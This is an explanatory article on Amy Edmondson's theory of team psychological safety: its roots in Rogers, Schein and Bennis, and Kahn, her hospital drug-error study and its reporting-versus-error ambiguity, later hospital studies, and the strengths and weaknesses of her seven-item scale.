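# Amy Edmondson's original theory of psychological safety and team learning, 1996 to 1999

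## Where did the idea of psychological safety come from?

Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher at Harvard University, set out her theory of psychological safety between 1996 and 1999. She argued that teams learn from their mistakes only when members believe that nobody will hold it against them if they speak up. Without that belief, people keep errors, doubts and questions to themselves, and the team lacks information that some of its members already have.

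*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk ...". Interpersonal risk is the chance that colleagues will think someone incompetent, reject them or punish them for something they say or do in front of others. Suppose a woman three weeks into a job is in a meeting where a colleague presents a sales figure that makes no sense to her, and everyone else is nodding. If she asks about it, she may learn something or even find a mistake the whole team has missed, but she may also look slow in front of the person who will write her first review. If she stays quiet, nothing happens to her. Silence can be the sensible choice for her even when it is bad for everyone else, because she takes all the risk of asking while the team gets most of the possible benefit.

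Edmondson described two kinds of harm that people risk here. One is damage to their image, which the sociologist Erving Goffman had studied in the 1950s under the name of saving face. The other is more tangible, since a bad impression may reach the people who decide on promotions, raises and project assignments. This is a problem for teams because they learn through the same acts that carry these risks. Edmondson used the term "learning behavior" for the activities through which a team gets information and adapts, such as seeking feedback, asking for help, talking about errors and experimenting. Nearly all of them require somebody to admit in front of others to not knowing something or having made a mistake.

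### From creativity to training groups

The phrase "psychological safety" predates Edmondson's work by decades. Carl Rogers, an American psychotherapist, used it in a 1954 essay on creativity, and the website Psych Safety's summary of *Towards a Theory of Creativity* credits him with coining it. Rogers wanted to know what makes creative work more likely. He thought it depended on inner conditions, such as openness to experience and judging one's work by one's own standards. He thought nobody could force these on another person, but the right outer conditions could help them develop. He proposed two outer conditions, psychological safety and psychological freedom. The second meant complete freedom to express things in symbols, though not to do whatever one liked.

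Rogers held that people come to feel safe when others accept them as having unconditional worth, understand them from their own point of view and don't evaluate them. He thought evaluation is always a threat and always makes people defensive, so that they shut some part of their own experience out of awareness. He still left room for others to react. Telling someone "I don't like your idea" leaves them free to judge it for themselves, while telling them the idea is good or bad subjects them to an outside standard.

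Few workplaces could meet that condition, because somebody there has to decide whether the work is good enough. Edmondson's version is much less strict, since colleagues may judge a piece of work to be poor as long as they do not embarrass, reject or punish the person who brought it to them. Still, Rogers considered groups as well as individuals. One of the seven hypotheses at the end of his essay was that groups offering more of these conditions would have more effective and harmonious relationships, and he asked how far industrial groups, among others, offered them.

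Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis brought the idea into organizations with their 1965 book, *Personal and Organizational Change Through Group Methods*, which Edmondson named as the idea's root. Their subject was "laboratory training", a kind of residential course that had developed over the previous two decades. Its central activity was the T-group (T for training), in which a small number of people met with a trained facilitator but no set structure, and learned from how they dealt with one another. *Sensitivity Training*, an article on the method, also lists lectures to help participants understand what had happened in the group, role playing, problem-solving exercises and practice in collaboration between groups. Justine Harris, in an early review of Schein and Bennis's book, noted that the aims were broad: insight into oneself, an understanding of what helps or hinders a group, and skill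 in diagnosing the behavior of people and organizations.

Members of a T-group had to hear frank accounts of how they came across to others and then try behaving differently in front of the same people. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Personal and Organizational Change Through Group Methods*, Schein and Bennis argued that people will do this only if they feel secure enough to experiment, make mistakes and show their uncertainty. People who feel threatened will defend their existing habits. Schein and Bennis therefore wanted a climate that encourages "provisional tries" and "tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt". Edmondson's definition covers retaliation and renunciation, which come from other people, but leaves out guilt, which a person can feel even when everyone else is being kind.

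Harris had reservations about the book. She wrote that people generally accepted that the training was effective, though perhaps without "towering scientific evidence". She also worried about privacy, suggesting that some people might prefer to examine themselves alone. Schein and Bennis opposed coercion but conceded that an employee could hardly stay away when a whole organization went through the training.

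Schein (1990), in *Organisational culture*, recalled that psychologists used to call the training setting a "cultural island" because it differed so much from where the trainees came from. Studies of leadership training in the 1940s and 1950s had found that foremen who changed a great deal on a course went back to their old attitudes once they returned to work. Researchers attributed this to the norms of the foremen's work groups. If so, a safe week on a course does little for a person whose own team punishes the new behavior, and the team is the place to look for safety.

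### Anxiety, and the individual at work

Schein then worked out why safety should matter for learning. He started from the work of the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who saw behavior as an equilibrium between forces that push for change and forces that resist it. Pushing harder tends to provoke equal resistance, so it is often easier to reduce the resistance. Lewin called the first stage of any change "unfreezing", and Schein (1995) divided that stage into steps in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory in the Field and in the Classroom*.

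The process begins with disconfirmation, which is information showing that things are not going as a person expected or hoped. If the person accepts the information and connects it to something they care about, they feel what Schein called survival anxiety, the sense that they will fail to meet their needs or goals unless they change. Often learning anxiety prevents this. It is the fear that admitting something is wrong, to oneself or to others, will lead to a loss of effectiveness, self-esteem and perhaps identity. People who feel it strongly ignore the information, call it irrelevant, blame somebody else or, most commonly, deny that it is true.

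Schein added that learning anxiety can rise in direct proportion to the disconfirming information, which explains why pressure alone so often fails. A manager who presents worse and worse figures to a frightened department may only get firmer denials. Psychological safety lowers learning anxiety enough for people to take in the bad news and want to act on it. Schein thought that coaching, breaking the task into small steps, working in groups and practicing where errors are welcome could all have this effect.

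His example came from Lewin's studies of housewives and unpopular cuts of meat such as liver and kidneys. The women were afraid that their neighbors would think less of them for serving such food. A program that just taught them how to use it sent them back to a community where only poor people ate it. Change became possible when the women met in groups, discussed their unspoken norms and adopted new ones together. Both the fear and its cure depended on what the women believed about each other.

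Schein had already written about the two fears in a 1993 article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Can Organizations Learn Faster?*, where he called them Anxiety 1 and Anxiety 2. The article grew out of an address to the World Economic Forum and was as much about leaders as their staff. Leaders, he wrote, fear that admitting their confusion will make their followers anxious, so they keep up an appearance of control. The article's full title refers to a green room where a dog gets electric shocks and learns to stay out. People hurt by earlier attempts at change may likewise avoid the next one, and so never find out whether it would hurt them too. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *The Psychologically Safe Healthcare Team*, Schein saw safety in 1993 as a way to get people past their defensiveness so that they could focus on shared goals and problems. Edmondson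 cited the article for a narrower point, that the ability to discuss errors productively is associated with organizational effectiveness.

Psychological safety does not guarantee good results. Schein began his career by studying prisoners of the Chinese Communists during the Korean War, some of whom came to believe, as their captors did, that they were guilty. He warned that unfreezing makes people ready to learn but does not determine what they learn.

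William Kahn, an organizational psychologist, came to the idea of safety by studying everyday work. In 1990 he published two field studies, one of counselors at a summer camp and one of members of an architecture firm. He asked when people put themselves fully into their jobs and when they hold back. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*, he concluded that people tacitly ask three questions in every situation: how meaningful is it to bring myself into this, how safe is it, and how available am I? Feeling safe meant feeling able to show oneself "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career".

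Kahn found several sources of psychological safety, including trusting relationships, supportive and consistent managers, and norms that made the limits clear. Rank also mattered, since people withdrew faster from a conflict with a superior than from one with an equal. In the architecture firm, staff had settled into something like family roles around a father figure, and a "favored son" had far more room to speak than a "bad son" did. Kahn meant the studies to generate a theory, and he did not test one. He also described safety as an individual's experience, so his account allowed for two people at neighboring desks to differ completely in how safe they felt.

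In 1999, Edmondson cited Schein and Bennis but neither Rogers nor Kahn, although her remark that people in a safe team "are comfortable being themselves" could have come from either man. Kahn had acknowledged both Rogers and Schein and Bennis's 1965 book. Later histories, such as Psych Safety's *A History of Psychological Safety*, tend to simplify this record into a single line from Rogers through Schein and Bennis and then Kahn to Edmondson. Her predecessors had mostly asked what a person needs in order to create, change or engage, whereas Edmondson wanted to describe a property of a team.

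### Two explanations of why teams succeed or fail

The 1999 paper combined two bodies of research whose researchers had paid little attention to each other's work. The first was on team effectiveness and was led by Richard Hackman, whom Edmondson thanked for extensive advice on her study. Hackman attributed a team's success mainly to how the organization sets it up, including whether it has a clear and compelling goal, a well-designed task, suitable members, and a supply of information, resources and rewards. He also thought leaders contributed by setting direction and coaching. Many researchers in this tradition concluded that structure and design mattered most, and some explicitly argued against spending effort on relations between members.

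This view appeals to people who run organizations because a company can change a team's budget or pay scheme more easily than its members' feelings about each other. Edmondson pointed out that these studies, despite their large samples, had not examined what leads a team to engage in learning behavior or what results from it. They could show that well-supported teams performed better, but not what the members of those teams did differently from day to day.

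The second body of research dealt with organizational learning. Some researchers treated learning as an outcome, meaning the routines an organization develops from the lessons of its history. In a 1978 book, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön treated it as a process of detecting and correcting error, and Edmondson followed them. She traced this view back to the philosopher John Dewey, who described learning as a cycle of planning an action, carrying it out, reflecting on it and modifying it. Argyris also distinguished between two depths of correction. *Teaching Smart People How to Fail* reproduces a passage in which he gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room gets cold. This is single-loop learning, which corrects a deviation from a fixed setting. Double-loop learning means asking whether the setting was right in the first place. At work, this requires people to examine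 how their own conduct adds to the problem, which they find threatening.

Argyris and Schön held that threat blocks learning. When people face possible embarrassment, they follow private rules for protecting themselves and others without being fully aware of it, and nobody raises the errors that most need discussion. Argyris and Schön thought this pattern was widespread and hard to break, and proposed that an expert help people see the rules they were following and learn better ones. The evidence came mostly from close qualitative studies, which described such conversations in detail but could not test a hypothesis across many teams.

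One tradition could explain differences between teams by their design, but it included little about fear. The other focused on fear but treated it as nearly universal, a failing of individuals that training might correct. Neither explained why people with no special training admit errors and ask for help in some parts of a company but not in others. Edmondson wrote that Argyris and Schön had not addressed the possibility that groups differ in their tacit beliefs about interpersonal threat and therefore learn to different degrees.

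In her 1996 study of hospital teams, Edmondson found that nurses in one hospital held opposite beliefs about what would happen to someone who reported a drug error. They all worked under the same senior management and policies, so the organization as a whole could not explain the difference. "It's not an 'organizational culture' effect," she later told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). She attributed the difference to the small work group, typically of four to 20 people, and to the particular doctors and nurse managers in it.

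## Did better-led hospital units make more medication errors, or report more?

Two physicians, Lucian Leape and David Bates, invited Edmondson to join a large study of drug errors in hospitals. Her job was to measure how well the staff of each unit worked together. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, since people who coordinate well should catch more of one another's mistakes.

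*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) describes the wider investigation, which covered 11 medical and surgical units at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital from February to July 1993. The researchers looked for adverse drug events, injuries to patients from a drug, and potential adverse drug events, errors that could have hurt someone but did not, through luck or because somebody stepped in. Trained nurses visited every unit at least once a day to ask staff for reports, and read each patient's record for signs that something had gone wrong. After a suspected error, an investigator from the same profession interviewed the people involved, promising them confidentiality and no disciplinary consequences. The researchers counted 247 adverse drug events, 70 of which came from errors, and 194 potential ones.

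For eight randomly selected units, Edmondson added preventable and potential adverse drug events together to get a detected error rate per thousand patient days. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7, according to Psych Safety's summary of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). She also sent a survey based on Hackman's questionnaire for cockpit crews to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 (55 percent) returned it.

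The results were the opposite of what she had predicted. Units that staff rated more highly tended to have higher detected error rates, which made them appear more dangerous for patients. The detected error rate had a rank correlation of .74 with nurse manager coaching, .74 with the quality of relationships in the unit and .76 with how well members thought their unit performed. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the units rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.)

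### Errors made and errors detected

Edmondson opened her paper with a nurse on an evening shift who noticed that a heart surgery patient's IV bag contained lidocaine instead of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient's care between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson considered their failure to notice the error as important as the error itself. Researchers can count a mistake like this only if someone notices it and either writes it down or tells a colleague or an investigator.

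The number of errors on record is the number made multiplied by the share that comes to light. If staff in a hypothetical unit make 20 errors and 90 percent come to light, investigators count 18. If staff in a second unit make 30 errors but only 20 percent come to light, investigators count 6. The first unit looks three times as bad as the second, although its staff made a third fewer errors.

Reporting would have to vary about tenfold between units to explain the whole range in Edmondson's data, though. If all eight units made errors at the same rate, and every error surfaced in the unit with the highest recorded rate (23.7), then fewer than 10 percent surfaced in the unit with the lowest (2.3). That seems low when investigators were reading the charts every day, so the units probably did differ somewhat in how many errors they made.

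Still, staff strongly influenced what the investigators learned. Leape and colleagues traced 130 of their 334 errors to physicians' orders, and somebody, usually a nurse, intercepted 63 of those before they reached the patient. Another 126 errors happened when nurses gave the drugs, and only two were intercepted. Nobody routinely checks a drug after the nurse at the bedside, who may be the only person who knows that anything went wrong. Leape and colleagues concluded that hospital staff willingly took part in finding and investigating errors. Edmondson's results suggest that they may have been much more willing in some units than in others.

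The detected error rate includes intercepted errors, so a unit can look worse because its nurses often catch physicians' bad orders. Edmondson found that interceptions were also more common in the units with better ratings. Staff there may have been better at noticing errors as well as more willing to talk about them, and a count of detected errors doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Evidence for the reporting explanation

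Patient mix is an unlikely explanation for the higher error rates in better-led units. Sicker patients need more drugs, which gives staff more chances to make mistakes, but when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness, the association between leadership and errors became slightly stronger. She also found no relation between the unit ratings she tested and adverse drug events that did not involve human error. If well-led units had frailer patients, one would expect more of those events there too. Neither check can show whether staff in well-led units made more errors or admitted more of them.

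More telling evidence came from a second researcher, who spent a couple of days watching and interviewing in each unit without knowing the error rates or survey results. He then ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The manager of the unit he found most open thought staff needed a "nonpunitive environment". At the other extreme, a nurse who had harmed a patient felt her manager was putting her "on trial". Harvard Magazine added that managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

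Edmondson called the observer's ranking "strikingly consistent" with the detected error rates, apart from one clear exception. (She republished the table in 2004 because a reader had found an error in the original, so the later version is the better one for checking the comparison.) The match is good evidence that more errors came to light where people spoke openly about them, but it does not show that the open units made no more errors than the others. A forgiving manager might make staff both franker and more careless, and an observer who ranked units on openness could not have told whether they also made more errors.

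Edmondson came closest to separating the two explanations when she split the errors by how investigators had learned of them. The rate of errors known only because staff had volunteered the information correlated .79 with nurse manager coaching and .76 with direction setting, meaning how far the manager gave the unit clear goals. For errors that also turned up in chart review, the correlations were only .31 and .41, and neither was statistically significant. If well-led units had made many more errors, the charts should have shown it too, since finding an error in a chart depends less on staff's willingness to report it, although staff do write the charts. The chart correlations were still positive, so they don't support Edmondson's original prediction that well-led units would make fewer errors.

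Her direct measures of willingness to report gave weaker support. A score for willingness correlated .55 with the detected error rate, and disagreement with the statement "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you" correlated .44. Neither correlation was significant, although the units did differ significantly in their answers to both measures. According to the reporting explanation, coaching raises the detected error rate by making people more willing to report. One would then expect willingness to correlate with that rate at least as strongly as coaching did, but it correlated less strongly, which is a problem for the explanation. The survey may have measured willingness poorly, especially if the most frightened people were among the 45 percent who did not reply.

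With only eight units, chance could also account for the gap. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly .07 to .95 for the correlation of .74 and about −.4 to .9 for the correlation of .44. The second interval is consistent with a strong relation, no relation or a modest one in the opposite direction. The reporting explanation predicts the contrast between .79 and .31 in the split by source, but the intervals around those two figures also overlap too much to establish a real difference.

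Edmondson acknowledged most of this. She wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably" with detected ones and that researchers could not separate them in most real organizations. She presented the idea that open, well-coordinated units make fewer errors as speculation. She claimed that willingness to report varies with how open people think their unit's leaders are, and that where errors have serious consequences, this willingness may affect the detected error rate more than the actual number of errors does. She proposed that a manager's reaction to mistakes starts a cycle. People keep their next error quiet after seeing a colleague humiliated, but are more likely to mention it after seeing a colleague helped, and each response confirms what the group already believed. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to improve, because the units that most need to learn from their errors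 may reveal the fewest.

Retellings often leave out the uncertainty. Psych Safety's entry on the paper states that better teams had higher rates "not because they made more mistakes", and that the study established error reporting as a measure of safety culture. Harvard Magazine described "almost a direct linear relationship" between detected errors and openness, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of .55 and .44 and a unit that did not fit the observer's ranking. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's library entry reverses the result, saying that errors were less common where teams coordinated. In a 2004 article, Edmondson herself introduced the reporting explanation with a "perhaps", but later in the article she wrote that groups reporting more errors are often in fact better than groups that report none.

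### Later hospital studies

Most later studies have found that hospital units with a better climate record fewer errors, although they should record more if the reporting explanation holds generally.

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units of ten Catholic hospitals in the United States. They asked about "safety organizing", which includes discussing errors and how to learn from them, and about trust in the nurse manager. They then counted the medication errors recorded in each unit's incident reporting system over the next six months. Units with more safety organizing had fewer reported errors, especially where nurses trusted their manager.

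Vogus and Sutcliffe argued against reading a high count of reported errors as a sign of a healthy unit. If it were one, they reasoned, units with high counts should do well on other measures of safety, but nurse managers rated those units lower on safety. Earlier studies had also linked a better safety climate to fewer back injuries among nurses, and more safety organizing to fewer patient falls.

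But these were counts of reported errors, and Vogus and Sutcliffe had no investigators reading charts. They cited earlier work in which reporting systems captured only 5 to 15 percent of medication errors (though more recent research had found reports adequate for routine errors). At those rates, two units with the same number of errors could differ threefold in their reports. Still, if people in a good climate report a larger share of their errors, that should raise the count, so a lower count suggests that they made fewer errors.

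The inference fails if people in a good climate stop filing reports for some other reason, and there is slight evidence that they might. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, reviewed a study of teamwork training for heart surgery staff in which medical errors fell but error reporting did not significantly increase. The study's researchers speculated that staff who now talked to each other more easily no longer saw much point in reporting minor errors to the hospital's system. Open conversation may replace formal reporting, in which case counting reports misses much of what Edmondson cared about.

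Chang and Mark (2010), in *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors*, studied 279 units and found that the effect of learning climate depended on staffing. Units with a poor learning climate reported more medication errors if registered nurses made up a smaller share of their staff. Again, the study measured reported errors, so a low count could have resulted from either good practice or errors going unreported.

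Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, came closest to Edmondson's question. They surveyed 54 nursing teams and measured psychological safety separately from the priority a team gives to following safety protocols, which other researchers often combine. They also measured the number of treatment errors that nurses reported to their head nurse. Teams with more psychological safety reported more errors, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. The relation between priority and reported errors was also stronger in teams with more psychological safety. One possible reason is that the number of reports follows the number of errors more closely where people feel free to speak, whereas careful and careless teams can both report very few errors where people are afraid.

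This is the best support for the reporting explanation among the later studies, but it does not show that psychological safety prevents errors, though some have read it that way. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012) said that the head nurses' emphasis on safety had reduced treatment errors, but the researchers had counted only the errors that nurses disclosed. Montgomery and colleagues wrote that Leroy and colleagues had found a negative relation between psychological safety and reported errors, which is the reverse of what the original abstract reports. Elsewhere in the same review, they cited the study as linking more psychological safety to more reporting.

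A study from Japan shows that one dataset can support both explanations. Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*, compared 98 departments of a university hospital. Psychological safety had the strongest negative association with incident reports per staff member, with a standardized coefficient of −0.67. But departments had more reports where supervisors put more emphasis on safety (+0.59) and where people got more feedback about errors (+0.32). Hata and colleagues suggested that the positive associations might reflect more active reporting, but took the negative one as a sign that psychological safety makes patients safer. The reports alone don't justify interpreting the associations differently.

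Another reason for caution is that psychological safety and supervisors' emphasis on safety were closely related across departments. When such variables go into one model, large coefficients with opposite signs can be unstable. In addition, the reports dated from 2018 to 2020 and the survey from April 2021, so people may have felt safer because their department had had fewer incidents. The result held when Hata and colleagues used only the reports from 2020, but those still came before the survey.

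The findings about supervisors resemble what Edmondson saw. After Vogus and Sutcliffe accounted for safety organizing and other differences between units, a unit that scored one point higher on their seven-point scale of trust in the nurse manager had about 22 percent more reported errors. *Relationships between nurse managers’ work activities, nurses’ job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* found more medication errors in units whose managers spent more time on planning and evaluation. It seems more likely that nurses tell a trusted or attentive manager about more of their mistakes than that such a manager causes them to make more. Still, managers may also pay closer attention to units that already have problems.

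Montgomery and colleagues searched for every quantitative study, up to February 2024, that related psychological safety to an objective patient safety outcome, and found only nine. Five reported a significant relation, but the outcomes ranged from medical errors to the physical restraint of psychiatric patients, and eight of the nine studies came from the United States. The reviewers drew no clear conclusion, partly because many reports can be a sign of either high or low psychological safety.

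To settle this, researchers need outcomes that can be detected even if nobody admits a mistake, rather than more counts of incident reports. Infections are a reasonable candidate because laboratory tests can detect them. Hofmann and Mark (2006) found that safety climate predicted both urinary tract infections and medication errors in a random national sample of hospitals. Their measure of climate covered both following safety protocols and responding constructively to errors, so either proper handwashing or speaking up could explain the result. A survey of 432 nurses, one of the nine studies in Montgomery and colleagues' review, used Edmondson's own scale and found no significant relation between a unit's psychological safety and its rate of bloodstream or urinary tract infections.

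## What exactly is team psychological safety, and how is it measured?

Team psychological safety is a belief about how other people will react. Edmondson thought that members mostly hold this belief tacitly, taking it for granted. Teams sometimes discuss such beliefs openly, but she did not think this changes their nature. One nurse in her hospital study said that mistakes there were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in a more punitive unit might have drawn the opposite conclusion, since a more dangerous mistake can bring a heavier punishment.

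Edmondson also required that the shared belief describe the team as a whole and that members hold similar views of it. She expected their views to converge because they work under the same conditions and go through the same events. If three people admit mistakes over a few months and the others respond with interest each time, most of the team will conclude that mistakes don't lead to rejection, including those who haven't admitted any yet. In *What Is Psychological Safety* (2025), she called safety "an emergent property of the group", even though individuals feel it. Kahn had described safety as an individual's experience, but by Edmondson's definition, a team whose members differ widely in how safe they feel has no shared belief to measure.

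### Cohesion, permissiveness and trust

A team can be close-knit without being psychologically safe. Edmondson cited Irving Janis's work on groupthink, in which members of a cohesive group become less willing to disagree with one another. People who value their place in a group may feel they have more to lose by objecting. But she also cited research in which familiarity made people less likely to conform and less likely to hold back unusual information. Closeness can apparently make people either more or less willing to speak up, so measuring a team's cohesion could not replace measuring its safety.

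Edmondson also wrote that psychological safety does not mean "a careless sense of permissiveness" or constant good feeling, so members of a safe team can still criticize poor work. More than 25 years later, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) were still explaining in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* that it does not mean being nice, getting one's way or having job security.

Trust is harder to separate from psychological safety. Edmondson defined trust as the expectation that other people's future actions will be favorable to one's interests, so that one is willing to be vulnerable to them. Expecting colleagues not to punish a question seems to fit that definition. She wrote that psychological safety involves trust but goes beyond it, because it also includes respect for each other's competence and caring about each other as people. For example, an engineer may trust a colleague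 to keep every promise but still not ask him a basic question, because she suspects he thinks little of her ability. Edmondson suggested that trust might be a foundation for respect and caring, though it would not necessarily produce them.

She returned to the problem in a 2004 chapter, *Psychological Safety, Trust, and Learning in Organizations*. According to Psych Safety's summary, she argued that trust is about what others will do, whereas psychological safety is about whether they will give *me* the benefit of the doubt when I ask a question or admit a mistake. This distinction is rather thin, since giving me the benefit of the doubt is also something others do. She also distinguished the two by time frame and level of analysis. The difference in level is the most useful because researchers can check it. Trust usually lies between two parties, so one member may trust some teammates and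 distrust others, but if safety belongs to the group, members should largely agree about it.

### From noticing an error to mentioning it

Suppose a designer realizes that she sent a supplier the wrong measurements. If she tells her team, they can correct the order before the parts arrive, but she may look incompetent. Edmondson added that people who worry about looking incompetent let themselves ignore or discount the harm their silence does to the team, so speaking up seems less useful to them as well as riskier.

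Edmondson gave no formula, but made-up numbers can illustrate how this works. Suppose correcting the order is worth 10 to the team and humiliation would harm the designer by 20. If she sees a 40 percent chance of humiliation, her expected harm is 8, and she would speak up if she gave the benefit its full weight. If worry makes her count only half the benefit, it shrinks to 5 and she stays quiet. In a safer team, she might put the chance at 10 percent. Her expected harm is then only 2, and she has less reason to discount the benefit, so she mentions the error.

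The team still has to act on the information. Edmondson thought psychological safety helps satisfy customers only indirectly, by making it easier for a team to take the right actions. She also expected people to speak up more readily if they believed their team could make good use of what they said. That belief is part of what she meant by team efficacy.

Edmondson treated learning as a process, so a team that asks its customers for feedback is engaging in learning behavior even if the answers are useless. This lets researchers test whether learning improves performance, which would be true by definition if "learning" meant getting better at the work.

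Learning behavior takes time and may yield nothing. Edmondson thought it could reduce efficiency in teams that do highly routine work with little need for improvement. On a machine-paced assembly line, the criteria for success are tight and the task supplies most of the feedback, so asking others for more is redundant. A team designing a new product has much more to gain from learning behavior. Production teams may still need some of it to manage themselves and occasionally improve their process.

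### The seven items

To prepare her questionnaire, Edmondson observed meetings of eight teams in a manufacturing company and interviewed team members and others who knew their work. She heard several related beliefs: that members respect each other's abilities, take an interest in each other as people, don't reject anyone for saying what they think, and have good intentions. One person said of their teammates, "They're not out to corrupt my success." In another team, people tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought.

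The scale has seven statements, which people rate from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). The first closely resembles a statement from her hospital survey. This table paraphrases all seven and shows how one person's answers turn into a score.

| Item | Content | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reversed) | The team often holds mistakes against people | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Members can raise problems and difficult issues | 6 | 6 |
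| 3 (reversed) | People sometimes reject others for being different | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | Taking a risk on this team is safe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 (reversed) | Asking other members for help is difficult | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | Nobody would deliberately undermine my efforts | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | The team values and uses my particular skills | 6 | 6 |

Agreeing with item 1, 3 or 5 indicates low safety, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 8. The scores then add up to 42, for a mean of 6.0, compared with 5.25 in Edmondson's sample. Without this reversal, the same answers would average 4.0, and someone who feels quite safe would appear neutral. Edmondson mixed positive and negative statements to limit the effect of habits such as agreeing with everything.

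The items don't match the concept perfectly. None of them covers whether members care about each other as people, although Edmondson considered this part of psychological safety. Items 3 and 7 are about acceptance and appreciation, so a warm team may score well on them even if nobody would dare to disagree. Item 2 comes close to describing learning behavior, which Edmondson measured with a separate scale that covers whether people often speak up to test assumptions.

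### Consistency and agreement

Edmondson reported a Cronbach's alpha of .82, which indicates that answers to the seven items varied together fairly consistently. Alpha increases with both the average correlation between items and the number of items, so a scale can have a respectable alpha even if its items are only moderately related. The 21 correlations between pairs of items ranged from .28 to .56, with an average of about .395. A standard formula then gives 7 × .395 / (1 + 6 × .395), or .82. Three items with the same average correlation would reach only .66.

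A team score requires teammates to agree with each other, as well as each person to answer consistently. Three people who score 6 and three who score 2 have an average of 4, as do six people who all score 4, but only the second group shares a belief. Edmondson therefore calculated the intraclass correlation, which was .39, so about 39 percent of the variation in answers lay between teams. The same calculation gave .03 for internal motivation and .04 for job involvement, which she considered properties of individuals. The contrast is good evidence that people were describing something about their team as well as their own temperament.

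The other 61 percent of the variation was within teams, and some of it was presumably real disagreement, so team members only partly shared the belief. Averaging their answers reduces the random part of this variation. With roughly eight answers per team, an intraclass correlation of .39 implies a reliability of about .84 for the team averages. But averaging still hides disagreement within a team, and in *What Is Psychological Safety* Edmondson cautioned that the scores are not definitive and that the variation in them matters.

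### Is it a new concept or an old one?

Even a consistent psychological safety scale could be measuring learning behavior, because the two overlap. To check, Edmondson ran a factor analysis, which groups items by how closely the answers go together, on the items from both scales. The items formed two groups that matched the scales exactly. This supports treating the scales as separate measures, but their team averages still correlated .80, so teams that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

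Edmondson had no comparable test for trust, since none of the scales she reported measured it. She conceded that her data "could not conclusively differentiate" psychological safety from related concepts, especially trust. Item 6, for example, measures the belief that nobody would deliberately undermine one's efforts, which is very close to trust as she defined it.

Liu, Ein and colleagues (2024) later collected some of the missing evidence in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*. They found eight correlations between Edmondson's scale and measures of trust, averaging .29. That is far lower than it should be if the scales measured the same thing, and surprisingly low even if trust is an ingredient of safety, as Edmondson held. Her scale correlated about as strongly with job satisfaction (.30) and more strongly with support (.47). Eight correlations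 from different studies can't settle how safety and trust are related, but they make it unlikely that the scale measures only trust.

### Problems in later use

Liu and colleagues reviewed 217 studies with 238 separate samples, and 55 percent of the samples used Edmondson's scale, with an average alpha of .80. Only six studies reported correlations between the same people's answers on two occasions, and these ranged from .27 to .98. About 85 percent of the studies included no validation of the scale they used.

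Liu and colleagues also called Edmondson's scale the least rigorous of the common ones, but the difference was small. They rated 70 percent of the samples that used it good or excellent, against 73 percent of all samples. The rating also partly reflects how researchers used the scale, since it depends heavily on things such as whether they altered it, translated it carefully or compared it with other measures. Liu and colleagues' more substantial criticism is that the scale treats safety as a single dimension, although trust and respect may be separate parts of it. A single score can't show which of the two a team lacks.

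Item 6 performed poorly in a Spanish version that Montenegro‐Méndez, Moriano León and Laguía González (2026) gave to 305 nurses in *Secure Base Leadership, Organizational Dehumanization, and Psychological Safety Among Intensive Care Nurses*. Its loading was −.28, so nurses who otherwise described their team as safe tended to disagree that nobody would undermine them. When the researchers dropped the item, alpha rose from .65 to .76, and the average share of the items' variance explained by the underlying factor rose from .39 to .45, still below the usual standard of .50.

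They blamed the wording, since earlier research had found that people tend to read the item as a negative statement. The nurses also answered on a scale from "never" to "always", which is confusing for a sentence that begins with "No one" and may have made this worse. In Edmondson's own sample, item 6 correlated between .34 and .45 with every other item, so the problem may lie in the translation or the answer format more than in the idea behind the question.

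Alpha has varied widely in other studies. Habibi Soola, Ajri-Khameslou and colleagues (2022), in *Predictors of patient safety competency among emergency nurses in Iran*, found an alpha of only .57 among 254 nurses. They suggested that the scale might be too short, but kept it because Edmondson had already validated it. However, she had obtained .82 with the same number of items, and alpha was .81 in an earlier study of the Persian version. Alpha describes a particular set of answers, so Edmondson's result in an American furniture company doesn't show that the scale was reliable among these nurses.

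Researchers have also changed the scoring. *Relationships between changing communication networks and changing perceptions of psychological safety* counted the items on which each person scored at least 6 after reverse-scoring. The person in the table would get 6 out of 7. Someone who scored 5 on every item would get 0 and someone who scored 6 on every item would get 7, although their ordinary means differ by only one point. Scores from studies that all cite "Edmondson's scale" may therefore not be directly comparable. *The impact of team psychological safety, occupational coping efficacy, and job satisfaction* even credits her with a 16-item scale with four dimensions.

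### Individual answers and claims about teams

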